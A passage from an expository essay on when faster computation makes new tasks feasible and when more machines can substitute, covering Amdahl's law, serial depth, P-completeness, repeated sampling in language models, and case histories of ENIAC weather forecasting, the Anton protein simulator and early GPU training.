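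Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of 1s. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, once they had enough data or were large enough, while the error averaged over all subtasks fell smoothly. So separate thresholds can produce smooth scaling, at least in a task designed to have them. The pattern was less clear in real language models, where predictions of some words improved suddenly at one model size but predictions of most words improved at several sizes, perhaps because they draw on many skills.

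The total jumps only if something prevents this averaging. That happens when many tasks need similar amounts of computation, as in the right-hand column of the table of threefold speedups, or when one task is worth far more than the others. Cotton-Barratt excludes the second case by assumption, because returns around such a discovery would be sharply discontinuous.

The number of feasible tasks can also jump when many tasks depend on the same one. Suppose that the company with the 30-hour job has 40 managers, each of whom needs a report that takes a minute to produce from the job's result. At 30 hours, none of the reports is available in time. When the speedup cuts the job to 20 hours, all 40 are. More generally, suppose a task with running time Cᵢ depends on task A, which has running time C_A. If each has to fit within the time limit separately, the limit must be at least the larger of the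 two. Every shorter task that depends on A therefore has an effective running time of C_A, so the distribution has a cluster there even if the tasks have nothing else in common.

Something similar seems to happen when neural networks learn. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites studies of "domino" effects between skills, and one in which training checkpoints show a language model learning component tasks before the composite tasks built from them. Such dependence can concentrate gains, but it can also delay them. A composite task needs all of its components, so learning one with less compute doesn't make the composite task possible until the model has learned the others.

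Although a task goes from unusable to usable in one step, if it ever does, people who don't know its cost should still make smooth forecasts. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggests that you are unsure of even a problem's order of magnitude if, for every X, you give at most about a 30% chance that its difficulty lies between X and 10X. If your uncertainty follows a normal distribution on the log scale, its standard deviation must then be at least 1.3 orders of magnitude, so you should give at most about a 15% chance that a threefold speedup will make this particular task usable.

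### Repeated tries

So far a task has either fitted within the limit or not. Many programs succeed only sometimes, and for them a speedup pays for more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 1% with ten attempts, 10% with 100, 63% with 1,000, and almost 100% with 10,000. A tenfold speedup allows ten times as many attempts on a fixed budget, so these three steps add about 9, 54 and 37 percentage points. The same speedup can therefore add six times as much to the chance of success, depending on how many attempts were possible before it.

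This threshold is quite blurred. When p is small, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts, and a speedup of 1.5 adds at most about 15 percentage points. The threshold looks sharper if the user requires a certain reliability. At p = 0.001, someone who needs a 90% chance of success needs 2,302 attempts. If they can run only 2,000, they have an 86% chance, which they consider useless. A speedup of 1.5 lets them run 3,000, which gives them a 95% chance. By the user's standard a capability has appeared, although the chance of success has risen by only 9 points.

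Extra attempts are useful only if somebody can pick out the successes. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. But when they chose the final answer by majority vote or by another model's rating, accuracy rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4%. A hundredfold speedup would have raised accuracy by less than one percentage point for a user with no better way of checking. On a set of real software faults, where automatic tests could check the fixes, 250 attempts raised the share that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct could fix from 15.9% to 56%.

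Even 56% is far below what the formula would give if every fault were equally hard. With p = 0.159 for all of them, 20 attempts would already fix 97%. Evidently the model fixes some faults easily and has almost no chance on others. Gemma-2B, a smaller model, follows the same pattern on a set of competition programming problems. It solved 0.02% of them with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, compared with the 86% it would have solved with 10,000 if the problems were equally hard.

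Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, work out what happens when p varies between problems. The chance of failing a given problem falls exponentially with N, but the average over many problems can fall far more slowly, because after many attempts nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with a tiny p. If p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is 1/(N + 1), so ten times as many attempts cut failures roughly tenfold. More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the failure rate eventually falls in proportion to N^(−b). With b = 0.3, halving the failures takes ten times as many attempts.

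Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on 128 mathematics problems with the Pythia family of language models. Individual problems followed the exponential law, and the average followed the slower one. The distribution model applies here too, with rounded steps instead of sharp ones, because each problem has its own critical number of attempts, around 1/p, and these numbers vary over several orders of magnitude.

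### Faster experiments

Researchers make repeated tries too. Suppose a researcher tests one idea at a time, each test takes 30 days, and each idea has a 2% chance of working. The researcher can test 12 ideas in a year, with a 22% chance of at least one success. If testing becomes three times as fast, the researcher can test 36 ideas and the chance rises to 52%, even though each experiment was already possible before the speedup.

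More money could buy the same thing by running several experiments at once, but only if the ideas are independent. Extra machines don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last, as in any computation whose steps must run in order.

This calculation is probably too generous, because researchers usually try their best ideas first. It also treats all successes as equally valuable. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* gives a reason to expect roughly logarithmic returns from longer searches. If a good idea combines several components, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. If each component has ten options, searching combinations with one more component takes ten times as many experiments. If an idea's value is proportional to its number of components, each tenfold speedup adds the same amount, as it does for exponential problems.

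In some fields, machines can now do most of the trial and error. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions are then changed further. One use is improving kernels, the small programs that run heavily used operations on a chip. According to Google DeepMind, improving a kernel used to take weeks of expert effort and now takes days of automated experiments. If three weeks became three days, a team could finish about seven such projects in the time it used to need for one.

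But testing an idea involves more than running it. Suppose that 20 of the researcher's 30 days go to computing and 10 to designing the experiment and interpreting the result. A threefold speedup of the computing then shortens the cycle to 16.7 days, not 10, so the researcher can test 21 ideas a year instead of 36. The chance of a success is then 35%. Even if the computing took no time, the researcher could test only 36 ideas a year.

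### Speeding up one part of a job

The general rule is Amdahl's law. Take a job that lasts one unit of time, and speed up a part that accounts for a fraction f of it by a factor s. The rest still takes 1 − f, and the improved part takes f/s, so the speedup of the whole job is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

The overall speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes. For the researcher, f is two-thirds, so making the computing three times faster makes the whole process 1.8 times faster, and no speedup of the computing could make it more than 3 times faster.

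The law is named after Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, although the paper that made the argument (Amdahl, 1967) contains no equations. The paper was about building computers from many processors working in parallel. Amdahl observed that about 40% of executed instructions were for managing data, that this share had barely changed in ten years, and that this work seemed to have to happen in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve the share, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. On that basis, Amdahl estimated that any number of processors could give at most a five- to sevenfold speedup.

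AlphaEvolve provides a recent example with a much smaller f. It found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into pieces, which made a kernel used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

Google DeepMind doesn't state the kernel's share of the training time, but Amdahl's law gives it. If "23%" means that the kernel runs at 1.23 times its old speed, its running time fell by 18.7%, and an overall saving of 1% implies a share of about 5.3%. If it means that the running time fell by 23%, the share is about 4.3%. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Alexander Novikov, a researcher on the project, speaks of improving the kernel's practical running time by 23%, which fits the second reading slightly better. Both shares are approximate because the 1% is rounded, but on either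 reading, eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%.

A 1% saving on a $100 million training run comes to $1 million. But training becomes only 1.01 times as fast, so the speedup brings within reach only runs that were over the limit by 1% or less. If developers had to finish in 90 days, a run of 90.5 days would now fit, but a run of 92 days would not. In the distribution model, with the limit at the median and a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, this speedup makes fewer than one task in a thousand newly usable. Even with a standard deviation of 0.25, it is about 0.7% of tasks. Unless the kernel is nearly the whole job, making it 23% faster is not comparable to the 25% speedup needed by the company with the 30-hour job.

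Other users may get much larger speedups from the same tool. Google Cloud reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double its training speed. By Amdahl's law, the part Klarna sped up must have taken at least half of the original training time.

Each part's share of the running time also changes as engineers optimize a program. Suppose a kernel takes 5% of the training time, and engineers then make everything else ten times faster. The kernel now takes about 34% of the remaining time, and cutting its running time by 23% would shorten training by 8% instead of 1%. An improvement that was too small to make a job practical at first may therefore be large enough once engineers have sped up the rest of the program.

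## When more machines can replace faster ones

Extra money mostly buys more machines, not faster ones. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reports that processor speeds levelled off around 2004 and that the limits of parallel computation became prominent after that. The more-compute reply assumes that a budget s times as large can replace a speedup of s, which depends on whether the job can be split among machines.

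Serial steps must run one after another because each needs the result of the last, while parallel steps can run at the same time on separate processors. Most jobs contain both.

### Total work and the longest chain

Let W be the time one machine would need to run every step, and let D be the time taken by the longest chain of steps where each step needs the previous one's result. Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, calls the length of this chain "true depth". With p machines, a job takes at least W/p, because the machines have to get through all the work, and at least D, because no machine can start a step before its input exists.

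The job need not take much longer than that. Suppose that no machine sits idle while a step is ready to run. Whenever a machine is idle, every ready step is already running, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. That can go on for at most D in total, with at most p − 1 machines idle. The running time T therefore satisfies pT ≤ W + (p − 1)D, or

T ≤ W/p + D(1 − 1/p).

A job of 1,000,000 steps that last a millisecond each takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, on one machine. The table shows how much adding machines can shorten that time, depending on the longest chain of steps that must run in order. It ignores the time machines spend exchanging data.

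| Longest chain | 1 machine | 10 machines | 1,000 machines | Unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (fully independent) | 1,000 s | 100 s | 1 s | 0.001 s |
| 100,000 steps | 1,000 s | 100 to 190 s | 100 to 101 s | 100 s |
| 1,000,000 steps (fully dependent) | 1,000 s | 1,000 s | 1,000 s | 1,000 s |

With a ten-minute deadline, the fully dependent job is too slow on any number of machines, but making each step 1.7 times as fast cuts it to 588 seconds. The deadline hardly matters for the fully independent job, because renting 1,000 machines for one second costs about as much as renting one for 1,000 seconds.

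Making every step s times faster divides both W and D by s, while using s times as many machines leaves D unchanged. More machines can therefore match the speedup only if the new total, s × p, is no larger than W/D. In the middle row, where W/D is 10, going from one machine to ten might give a tenfold gain, but adding any number of machines to an existing 1,000 can give at most 1%.

This can reverse the earlier order, in which the reply was most convincing for the largest of the three investors. A buyer who already runs a job on very many machines is the most likely to have reached the point where only a faster chain helps.

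The company with the 30-hour job and the 24-hour limit can use the same formula. If its longest chain takes 18 hours, two machines are enough. At 23 hours it may need seven, and at 25 hours no number will do. In that last case the company could still combine the two remedies. A speedup of only 1.05, instead of the 1.25 needed on one machine, shortens the chain to 23.8 hours, after which 25 machines are enough to meet the deadline. (Amdahl's law covers the special case where one part of a job is entirely serial and the rest divides perfectly.)

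### A long chain may belong only to the program

A problem may not require a long chain of dependent steps even if a program that solves it has one. For example, a program can add up a million numbers by keeping a running total. Each addition needs the previous total, so the chain has 999,999 steps. A different program can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, which takes the same number of additions but finishes in 20 rounds.

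Determinants are a less obvious case. A determinant is a number computed from a square table of numbers, usually by Gaussian elimination, which clears the table one column at a time, with each column depending on the last. But *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a general result that covers determinants. If a family of polynomials has modest degree and can be computed with a modest number of additions and multiplications, then it can also be computed with a longest chain of dependent steps of order (log n)². With base-2 logarithms, (log n)² is about 100 when n is 1,000 and about 400 when n is a million. The actual chain length is some constant times that, and shortening the chain may require far more processors.

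Even a program with thousands of steps in sequence may do little serial computation. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise a little at a time, are an example. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that the common kind, whose network has a fixed number of layers, can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, however many denoising steps it takes. The proof assumes a well-trained network and an answer whose complexity doesn't grow with the input. They note that one image generator stopped improving after 300 steps, and a system for estimating distances in pictures did about as well with 5 steps as with 100.

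### P-completeness

Theorists ask whether every problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, also has a program with a short chain of dependent steps. They call a problem efficiently parallel if its running time on inputs of size n can be cut to a fixed power of log n, using a number of processors that grows only polynomially with n. *The Complexity of the Comparator Circuit Value Problem* (2012) reports that theorists believe some problems in P are not efficiently parallel.

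The main candidate for an inherently sequential problem is the circuit value problem. You are given a diagram of logic gates and the values of its inputs, and you have to find the final output. Each gate computes a 0 or 1 from the inputs or the outputs of earlier gates. It is easy to evaluate the gates in order but hard to skip ahead, because a gate's output may depend on everything before it.

Any polynomial-time computation can be translated into a logic circuit, and the translation is easy to do in parallel. So an efficient parallel method for the circuit value problem would provide one for every problem in P. A problem in P with this property is called P-complete. *The Computational Complexity of Generating Random Fractals* reports that researchers have identified many P-complete problems but have not found an efficient parallel method for any of them. This is good evidence, though not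 proof, that none exists.

In principle, extra machines can always shorten a chain of sequential steps, but the number needed grows exponentially with the amount of information each step passes to the next. Suppose a program passes on ten bits. To halve its running time, one machine runs the first half while 1,024 others run the second half, each starting from a different possible value of those ten bits. When the first machine finishes, its result shows which of the others started from the right value. If the program passes on 64 bits, the same method takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ machines, which nobody could afford, and most programs pass on far more than 64 bits.

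### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues apply these ideas to machine learning. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important problems requires more serial computation, not only more parallel computation. Their examples include reasoning, decision-making and modelling systems that change over time.

They illustrate it with Sudoku, where the solver fills a grid with digits so that none repeats in any row, column or box. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but a hard puzzle requires a long chain of deductions because each square depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra solvers speed up only the stack.

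Liu and colleagues formally call a problem parallel if it is in the class TC (threshold circuits) and inherently serial if it is not. A problem is in TC if it can be solved by circuits whose width grows at most polynomially with the size of the input and whose depth grows at most as a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. The circuits may use ordinary logic gates and majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Depth corresponds closely to parallel time and width to the number of processors, as *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics* explains.

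They propose that four kinds of problem are inherently serial.

- Cellular automata. These are rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule. In one called Rule 110, each cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours, but the system can carry out any computation.
- Many-body mechanics. Colliding billiard balls can also imitate any computer, so a general shortcut for predicting their positions would be a shortcut for every computation.
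- Sequential decisions. Liu and colleagues construct decision problems in which even choosing approximately the best action is inherently serial.
- Mathematical questions. A school word problem can be drawn as a network of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones, much like the circuit value problem with arithmetic instead of logic.

The case is weakest for mathematical questions. A school problem has only a few steps, and the result behind the determinant example shows that a computation with a lot of arithmetic can still have a short chain of dependent steps. A problem can also resemble a P-complete problem without being P-complete.

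Some experimental evidence suggests that depth matters. A standard Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of dependent steps in one pass, however long the input. Keiblinger tested networks on small computer programs in which nobody can know whether an instruction will run until the previous one has finished. Transformers and other networks that process their input in parallel became much less accurate as the programs got deeper. A one-layer LSTM, an older design that reads its input strictly in order, handled much deeper programs.

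Liu and colleagues also reproduce results on controlling a simulated humanoid robot. A network with 8 layers of width 256 did better than one with 4 layers of width 4,096, even though the wider one had roughly 128 times as many weights between its layers. That fits the hypothesis, but the deeper network could also have been easier to train for some other reason. A language model can do more sequential computation without extra layers by writing out its reasoning one token at a time, so experiments on serial and parallel token budgets also bear on the hypothesis.

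Liu and colleagues state several limits to their argument. Their claims are about the worst case, so a parallel method may work on most examples that arise in practice. A parallel method may also find an approximate answer that is good enough. For problems outside P, the amount of work is a bigger obstacle than the length of the chain.

The hypothesis also rests on the unproved belief that TC is smaller than P. In November 2026, AI systems proved several long-standing conjectures about the difficulty of computation, but according to Computational Complexity, one of the biggest of these proofs provides no technique for separating traditional classes such as TC and P. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, now feels that the field is not far from a proof that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Such a proof would not by itself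 show that TC is smaller than P.

More important for the threshold argument, "inherently serial" describes how running time grows and doesn't rule out a large constant-factor gain from more machines. To find the value of one cell in Rule 110 after 1,000 rows, a program has to update about a million cells. The rows must be computed in order, but all the cells in a row can be updated at once. If each update takes a millisecond, one machine needs about 17 minutes, and 1,000 machines need between one and two seconds. A company with a ten-minute deadline could therefore buy more machines, even though the problem is P-complete. To know whether more machines can replace a speedup, the company needs the total work (W) and the longest chain of dependent steps (D) for its actual job, which it can't get from the complexity class.

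### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

A search for a proof can be divided very well, because different searchers can try different ideas. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), says that the successful group had about 10,000 AI agents working at once and reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

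If all 10,000 agents had run throughout, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. The real figure for this group is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, which would take a single agent 41 years at 100 tokens per second. By either estimate, running the agents in parallel saved decades, assuming that a lone agent would have needed to do about the same work.

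A large company could afford the cost. OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens from all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. At that price, the 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million, whether 10,000 agents generated them in four days or one agent generated them over several decades.

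Parts of the project still had to happen in order. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Only after they succeeded did OpenAI concentrate on Navier–Stokes, giving their result to the agents it moved to that problem. Later it collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. After the agents had a proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The search might have been faster with 20,000 agents, but there is no reason to expect it would have taken exactly 44 hours.

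### Memory and communication

More machines also provide more memory. In the FlashAttention example with 65,536 tokens, the full attention tables don't fit on one chip. But the sixteen copies of the operation are independent, so each of two 80-gigabyte chips can hold eight tables, which take up about 69 gigabytes. Splitting the job this way requires little communication because the chips don't need to exchange the tables. Each copy's result is a list of 64 numbers per token, or 8.4 megabytes at two bytes per number, about a thousandth of the size of its table.

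Communication adds much more time when the steps depend on data held by different machines. Suppose the fully dependent job of a million steps doesn't fit in one machine's memory, and each step has to wait half a millisecond for a value from another machine. Spreading the job across several machines makes it fit, but it then takes 25 minutes instead of 17, so it would miss a 20-minute deadline. Adding still more machines wouldn't help, because each step would still have to wait for its value before the next could start.

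A program can also save memory by doing more computation on the same machine. Keiblinger trained a network that reads long sequences in order. Training works backwards through the sequence using intermediate results, and storing them all would take memory proportional to the sequence's length. Keiblinger's program recomputes them as needed, which keeps the memory they use roughly constant but slows training.

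### Which limits yield to spending

In the table, the deadline has two rows because the remedy depends on the longest chain.

| Limit | What money can buy | When that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | More machine time | Whenever someone is able and willing to pay for the total work |
| Deadline, if the longest chain fits within it | More machines | When there are enough of them for the total work and they don't lose too much time exchanging data |
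| Deadline, if the longest chain is too long | A faster processor | When one is for sale that brings the chain under the deadline. Otherwise the buyer needs faster steps, a method with a shorter chain, or a less exact answer |
| Memory | A machine with more memory, or several machines | When the job can be split and still meets its deadline after the time spent on communication |

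## Case histories: weather forecasts, protein simulation and neural networks

### Weather forecasts

A weather forecast is useful only if it is finished before the weather arrives. During the First World War, the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson calculated by hand how the air pressure at one point would change over six hours. According to NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, this took him six weeks, 168 times as long as the period he was forecasting. He estimated that 64,000 people calculating together could keep pace with the weather over the whole globe.

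Richardson's forecast was also wrong. His calculation, published in 1922, showed the pressure rising by 145 hectopascals in six hours, although the barometer had been nearly steady. (Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,000 hectopascals.) The error came from his starting data. Pressure rises when more air flows into a region than out of it, so the change depends on a small difference between two large flows, and small errors in the measured winds can be larger than that difference. Lynch (2004), in *Richardson's Forecast*, gives the example of a square of land 15 km across. If the wind keeps entering on one side one metre per second faster than it leaves on the other, the pressure doubles in about four hours.

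*The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007) describes a reconstruction of Richardson's forecast on a computer. The program reproduced his pressure rise of 145 hectopascals from the original data, but gave a change of less than one hectopascal after the data were adjusted to bring the pressures and winds into balance. Without this adjustment, Richardson's forecast would have been useless even if 64,000 clerks had finished it on time.

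In 1950 a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first computer weather forecasts on the US Army's ENIAC. The machine had so little internal memory that the group had to punch intermediate results onto about 100,000 cards. In 33 days and nights they produced four forecasts, each for 24 hours ahead. Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann (1950) report in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* that a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, which put ENIAC almost exactly at the feasibility threshold. Much of that time was spent handling cards, and the group thought a better routine could cut it to 12 hours on the same machine.

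Two years later, the computer John von Neumann had been building in Princeton made the same forecast in five minutes. Lynch (2008) recounts in *The ENIAC Forecasts* that Charney later said the 24 hours had mattered little, because speed was "purely a technological problem".

Charney's equations were part of the reason the forecast was practical. A forecasting program divides the map into a grid, calculates how the air at each grid point is changing, moves everything forward by a short time step, and repeats. The step has to be short enough that the fastest waves in the equations travel no more than about one grid interval, or errors grow until they swamp the forecast. In the fuller equations, the fastest waves are gravity waves, which travel at about 300 metres per second and have little effect on the weather. Including them would have required steps of 15 minutes or less, or at least 96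 steps for a 24-hour forecast.

Charney derived simplified equations that have no gravity waves. The version for ENIAC describes a single level of the atmosphere, where each parcel of air keeps its total spin (its own plus the Earth's) as it moves. The group used time steps of one hour, then two, then three, and the forecasts were practically identical. Lengthening the step from one hour to three cut a 24-hour forecast from 24 steps to 8. Simplifying the equations gives a constant-factor speedup, because a finer grid requires shorter steps in the same proportion for both the original and the simplified equations.

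The table separates the two contributions. The times for the fuller equations are estimates that assume every step takes equally long. They may be too high, because Charney and colleagues considered the fuller equations easier to solve at each step.

| Equations | Steps | Time on ENIAC, 1950 | Time on the Princeton machine, 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller equations, one level | about 96 | 4 to 12 days | 20 to 60 minutes |
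| Charney's simplified equation | 8 to 24 | about 24 hours | 5 minutes |

The simplified equation cut the number of steps by a factor of 4 to 12, and the new machine was 288 times as fast as ENIAC. On a logarithmic scale, the equation accounted for 20% to 30% of the total gain and the machine for the rest. But without the simplified equation, the 1950 forecasts would have been days late. By 1952 the Princeton machine could have met the deadline with either set of equations, at least for a single level. The simplification also removed the rapid oscillations that had spoiled Richardson's forecast, which a faster machine could not have done.

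The ENIAC forecasts might have been possible earlier with enough people calculating by hand. Von Neumann estimated that one person would have needed five years to do the work. If that covers all four forecasts, and a working year has 2,000 hours, each forecast takes 2,500 hours of labour. About 210 people could then finish one in 12 hours, provided that they could share the work of each time step. The steps have to happen in order, but most of the work within a step can be split among the grid points. A government could have paid that many clerks, but Charney and colleagues warned that their method of solving the equation was unsuitable for hand calculation, so the real number might be much higher.

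Before 1948, forecasters lacked suitable equations more than they lacked labour. Charney published the theory behind his simplified equations only that year, and almost nobody expected the single-level version to give accurate forecasts. Even he was surprised by how well it worked. The argument that more clerks could have done the job is therefore plausible for 1949, but before 1948 they could have solved only equations that were too slow to solve, too sensitive to bad data, or both. Simplifying had one precedent, a crude method that moved the pressure pattern along at a constant speed. Felix Exner, working in Vienna, used it to produce a realistic four-hour forecast, which he published in 1908.

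### From a forecast on time to a useful forecast

The four ENIAC forecasts met or nearly met the deadline, but they were not very good. Charney and colleagues called the first "uniformly poor". It was for an intense storm over the United States, and the grid points were 736 km apart, too far to represent the storm properly. ENIAC's memory was too small for a finer grid over the same area.

Lynch later repeated the forecasts and compared them with the simplest prediction, that nothing would change. The first forecast had a larger typical error in the height of a pressure surface than predicting no change (113 metres against 95), the second had a smaller one (99 against 115), and the other two were about level. On a score for predicting the gradients that drive the wind, three of the four forecasts were clearly better than predicting no change and the other was about level. So the group reached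 the necessary speed before its forecasts were clearly good enough.

The US Weather Bureau and the weather services of the Air Force and Navy set up a joint unit in July 1954, which began issuing routine computer forecasts in May 1955. The unit had a faster computer and used a model with three levels, which took more computation than Charney's single level and was supposed to represent storms better. An earlier success with a severe storm in November 1950 had encouraged this hope, but it turned out to be a fluke. The models with several levels consistently gave worse forecasts than the single-level one, so the forecasters went back to it. Lynch dates the start of regular operations with the single-level model to 1958.

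Forecasters in Washington brought back the fuller equations in 1966, using a six-level model on a much faster computer, a CDC 6600. By then meteorologists also knew how to balance the starting data. The error score for one-day forecasts immediately fell by about five points, the clearest improvement in this history, although the computer, the equations and the treatment of data had all changed since the 1950s.

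Forecast skill improved smoothly over the longer run. After about 15 years, 72-hour forecasts were as good as the earlier 36-hour ones, and Lynch estimates that forecasts generally gained one useful day per decade. After about fifty years, the European forecasting centre's computers were about ten billion times as fast as ENIAC. If faster computers accounted for the whole gain, each extra day would have required a hundredfold speedup, and a speedup of 1.5 would have added about two hours. Observations and methods also improved, so speed alone probably added less.

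Faster computers improve forecasts slowly, partly because a finer grid requires much more computation. Halving the distance between grid points in a single-level model gives four times as many points and requires twice as many time steps, so the work rises eightfold. A tenfold speedup therefore allows a grid only 2.15 times finer in the same running time.

### A millisecond in the life of a protein

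Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into particular shapes and change shape as they function. Researchers study these movements with molecular dynamics, in which a program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms very slightly, and repeats. Each step typically covers only about 2.5 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), while many important changes take microseconds or milliseconds. Simulating one millisecond takes about 400 billion steps, and each step depends on the one before.

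By 2008 the longest published simulation of this kind, which modeled every atom of the protein and individual water molecules, covered 10 microseconds and took more than three months on a supercomputer. At the same speed, a simulation a hundred times as long would have taken more than 25 years. In practice, researchers were limited to what they could simulate in a few months.

D. E. Shaw Research, a New York laboratory, built a computer called Anton for this one kind of calculation. In *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, Shaw, Dror and colleagues describe a simulation of 1,031 microseconds of the motion of a small protein, BPTI, in water. Anton simulated 9.8 microseconds a day, so the run took about 105 days. The 10-microsecond simulation took a similar amount of time but covered a period about a hundredth as long. Later improvements to the software and clock speed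 raised the rate for a comparable simulation to 18.2 microseconds a day, which would cut the time to 57 days.

The size of the speedup depends on the comparison. On a standard benchmark protein, Anton simulated 16.4 microseconds a day. Researchers using ordinary clusters typically got about 0.1, which makes Anton 164 times as fast. The best cluster run reached 0.471, which makes Anton only 35 times as fast. The 1,031-microsecond BPTI simulation would take about 28 years at the typical cluster rate and about six years at the best one. Six years is a long time to wait for one result, but the run would have been possible. These times are approximate because the benchmark has about a third more atoms than the BPTI simulation.

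A bigger cluster would not have helped. The fastest cluster run used 512 machines and only two of the eight processor cores in each. Adding machines or using more cores slowed the simulation, because the processors spent more time exchanging data. The simulation's many steps must run one after another, and each was already about as fast as extra ordinary machines could make it. Even on Anton, quadrupling the nodes from 128 to 512 made the benchmark run only 2.2 times as fast.

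Anton's designers made each step faster in two ways. Messages between its processors take tens of nanoseconds, compared with microseconds on an ordinary cluster. Anton also has circuits that do little except calculate forces between nearby particles. Those forces take 64% of the running time in a standard program, so by Amdahl's law, speeding up that part alone could make the program at most 2.8 times as fast. The designers therefore adapted other work to run on these circuits, including most of the long-distance force calculation, which left only 4% of the original workload for Anton's more flexible processors.

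Some of these changes would have been bad choices on any other machine. Replacing some long-distance calculations with more short-distance ones, for example, nearly doubled the running time on an ordinary processor core but more than halved it on Anton. Because Anton's hardware and methods were designed for each other, their contributions to the speedup are hard to separate.

More money could have produced the result earlier only if someone had spent it on building a special machine, as D. E. Shaw Research did with Anton. The more-compute reply is true of Anton if "more compute" includes designing a new kind of processor, but that is nearly the same as saying that someone could have invented the speedup sooner.

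### Many short simulations instead of one long one

Folding@home took the opposite approach to slow folding, using a large number of volunteers' computers that each run a short simulation and hardly communicate with each other. In 2010 Voelz, Bowman, Beauchamp and Pande used the project to study NTL9(1–39), a protein fragment that takes about 1.5 milliseconds on average to fold. Their simulations covered up to about 40 microseconds each, and the protein folded in a small number of them.

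This can work because folding is partly random. Suppose an unfolded protein has the same small chance of folding in every microsecond, however long it has been unfolded. If it takes 1.5 milliseconds to fold on average, the chance of folding within 40 microseconds is 1 − e^(−0.04/1.5), or about 2.6%. A thousand such runs, which could all take place at the same time, would contain about 26 folding events. Voelz and colleagues estimated a folding rate from their events that agreed well with the rate in laboratory experiments. They also grouped the shapes in their simulations into 2,000 states and estimated how often the protein moves from one to another, to piece together whole folding paths from many separate runs.

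The calculation depends on folding having a single slow step. If folding has two slow steps that must happen in order, each with an average wait of 0.75 milliseconds, the average total is still 1.5 milliseconds. But the chance that both happen within 40 microseconds is only 0.14%, so a thousand runs would probably contain one or two complete foldings. Researchers can still combine runs that each cover part of the path, but the result then depends on whether they grouped the protein's shapes correctly.

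Anton's long simulation, by contrast, is one continuous record, so researchers can see which states BPTI enters, in what order, and how long it stays in each. Shaw and colleagues report behaviour that does not appear within a few microseconds. Some of it was behaviour they had not expected, and it explained earlier laboratory measurements. In another Anton simulation, of 236 microseconds, the viral protein gpW unfolded and refolded several times. But one record is a small sample. If an event happens on average once per millisecond, a simulation of 1,031 microseconds has about a 36% chance of missing it.

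The two projects are not a controlled comparison. The BPTI simulation started with the protein already folded and examined how it moves. Folding@home simulated how a different protein folds, and it replaced individual water molecules with an averaged background, which reduces the computation needed for each step. Both also depend on approximate formulas for the forces between atoms, and Shaw and colleagues left open how reliable those formulas are over such long periods. Still, the two projects show that many slow computers could replace a fast one for estimating a folding rate, but not for producing an unbroken record of a single protein over a millisecond.

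### Neural networks move to graphics processors

In the 2000s, training a large neural network could take weeks, so most researchers trained small ones. Graphics processors, chips with hundreds of simple cores, were made for drawing computer games, but researchers had begun to use them for other calculations. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used them to train deep belief networks, which are layered networks that learn from unlabelled data. Recent applications had used networks with 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters, and Raina and colleagues wanted to train one with 100 million.

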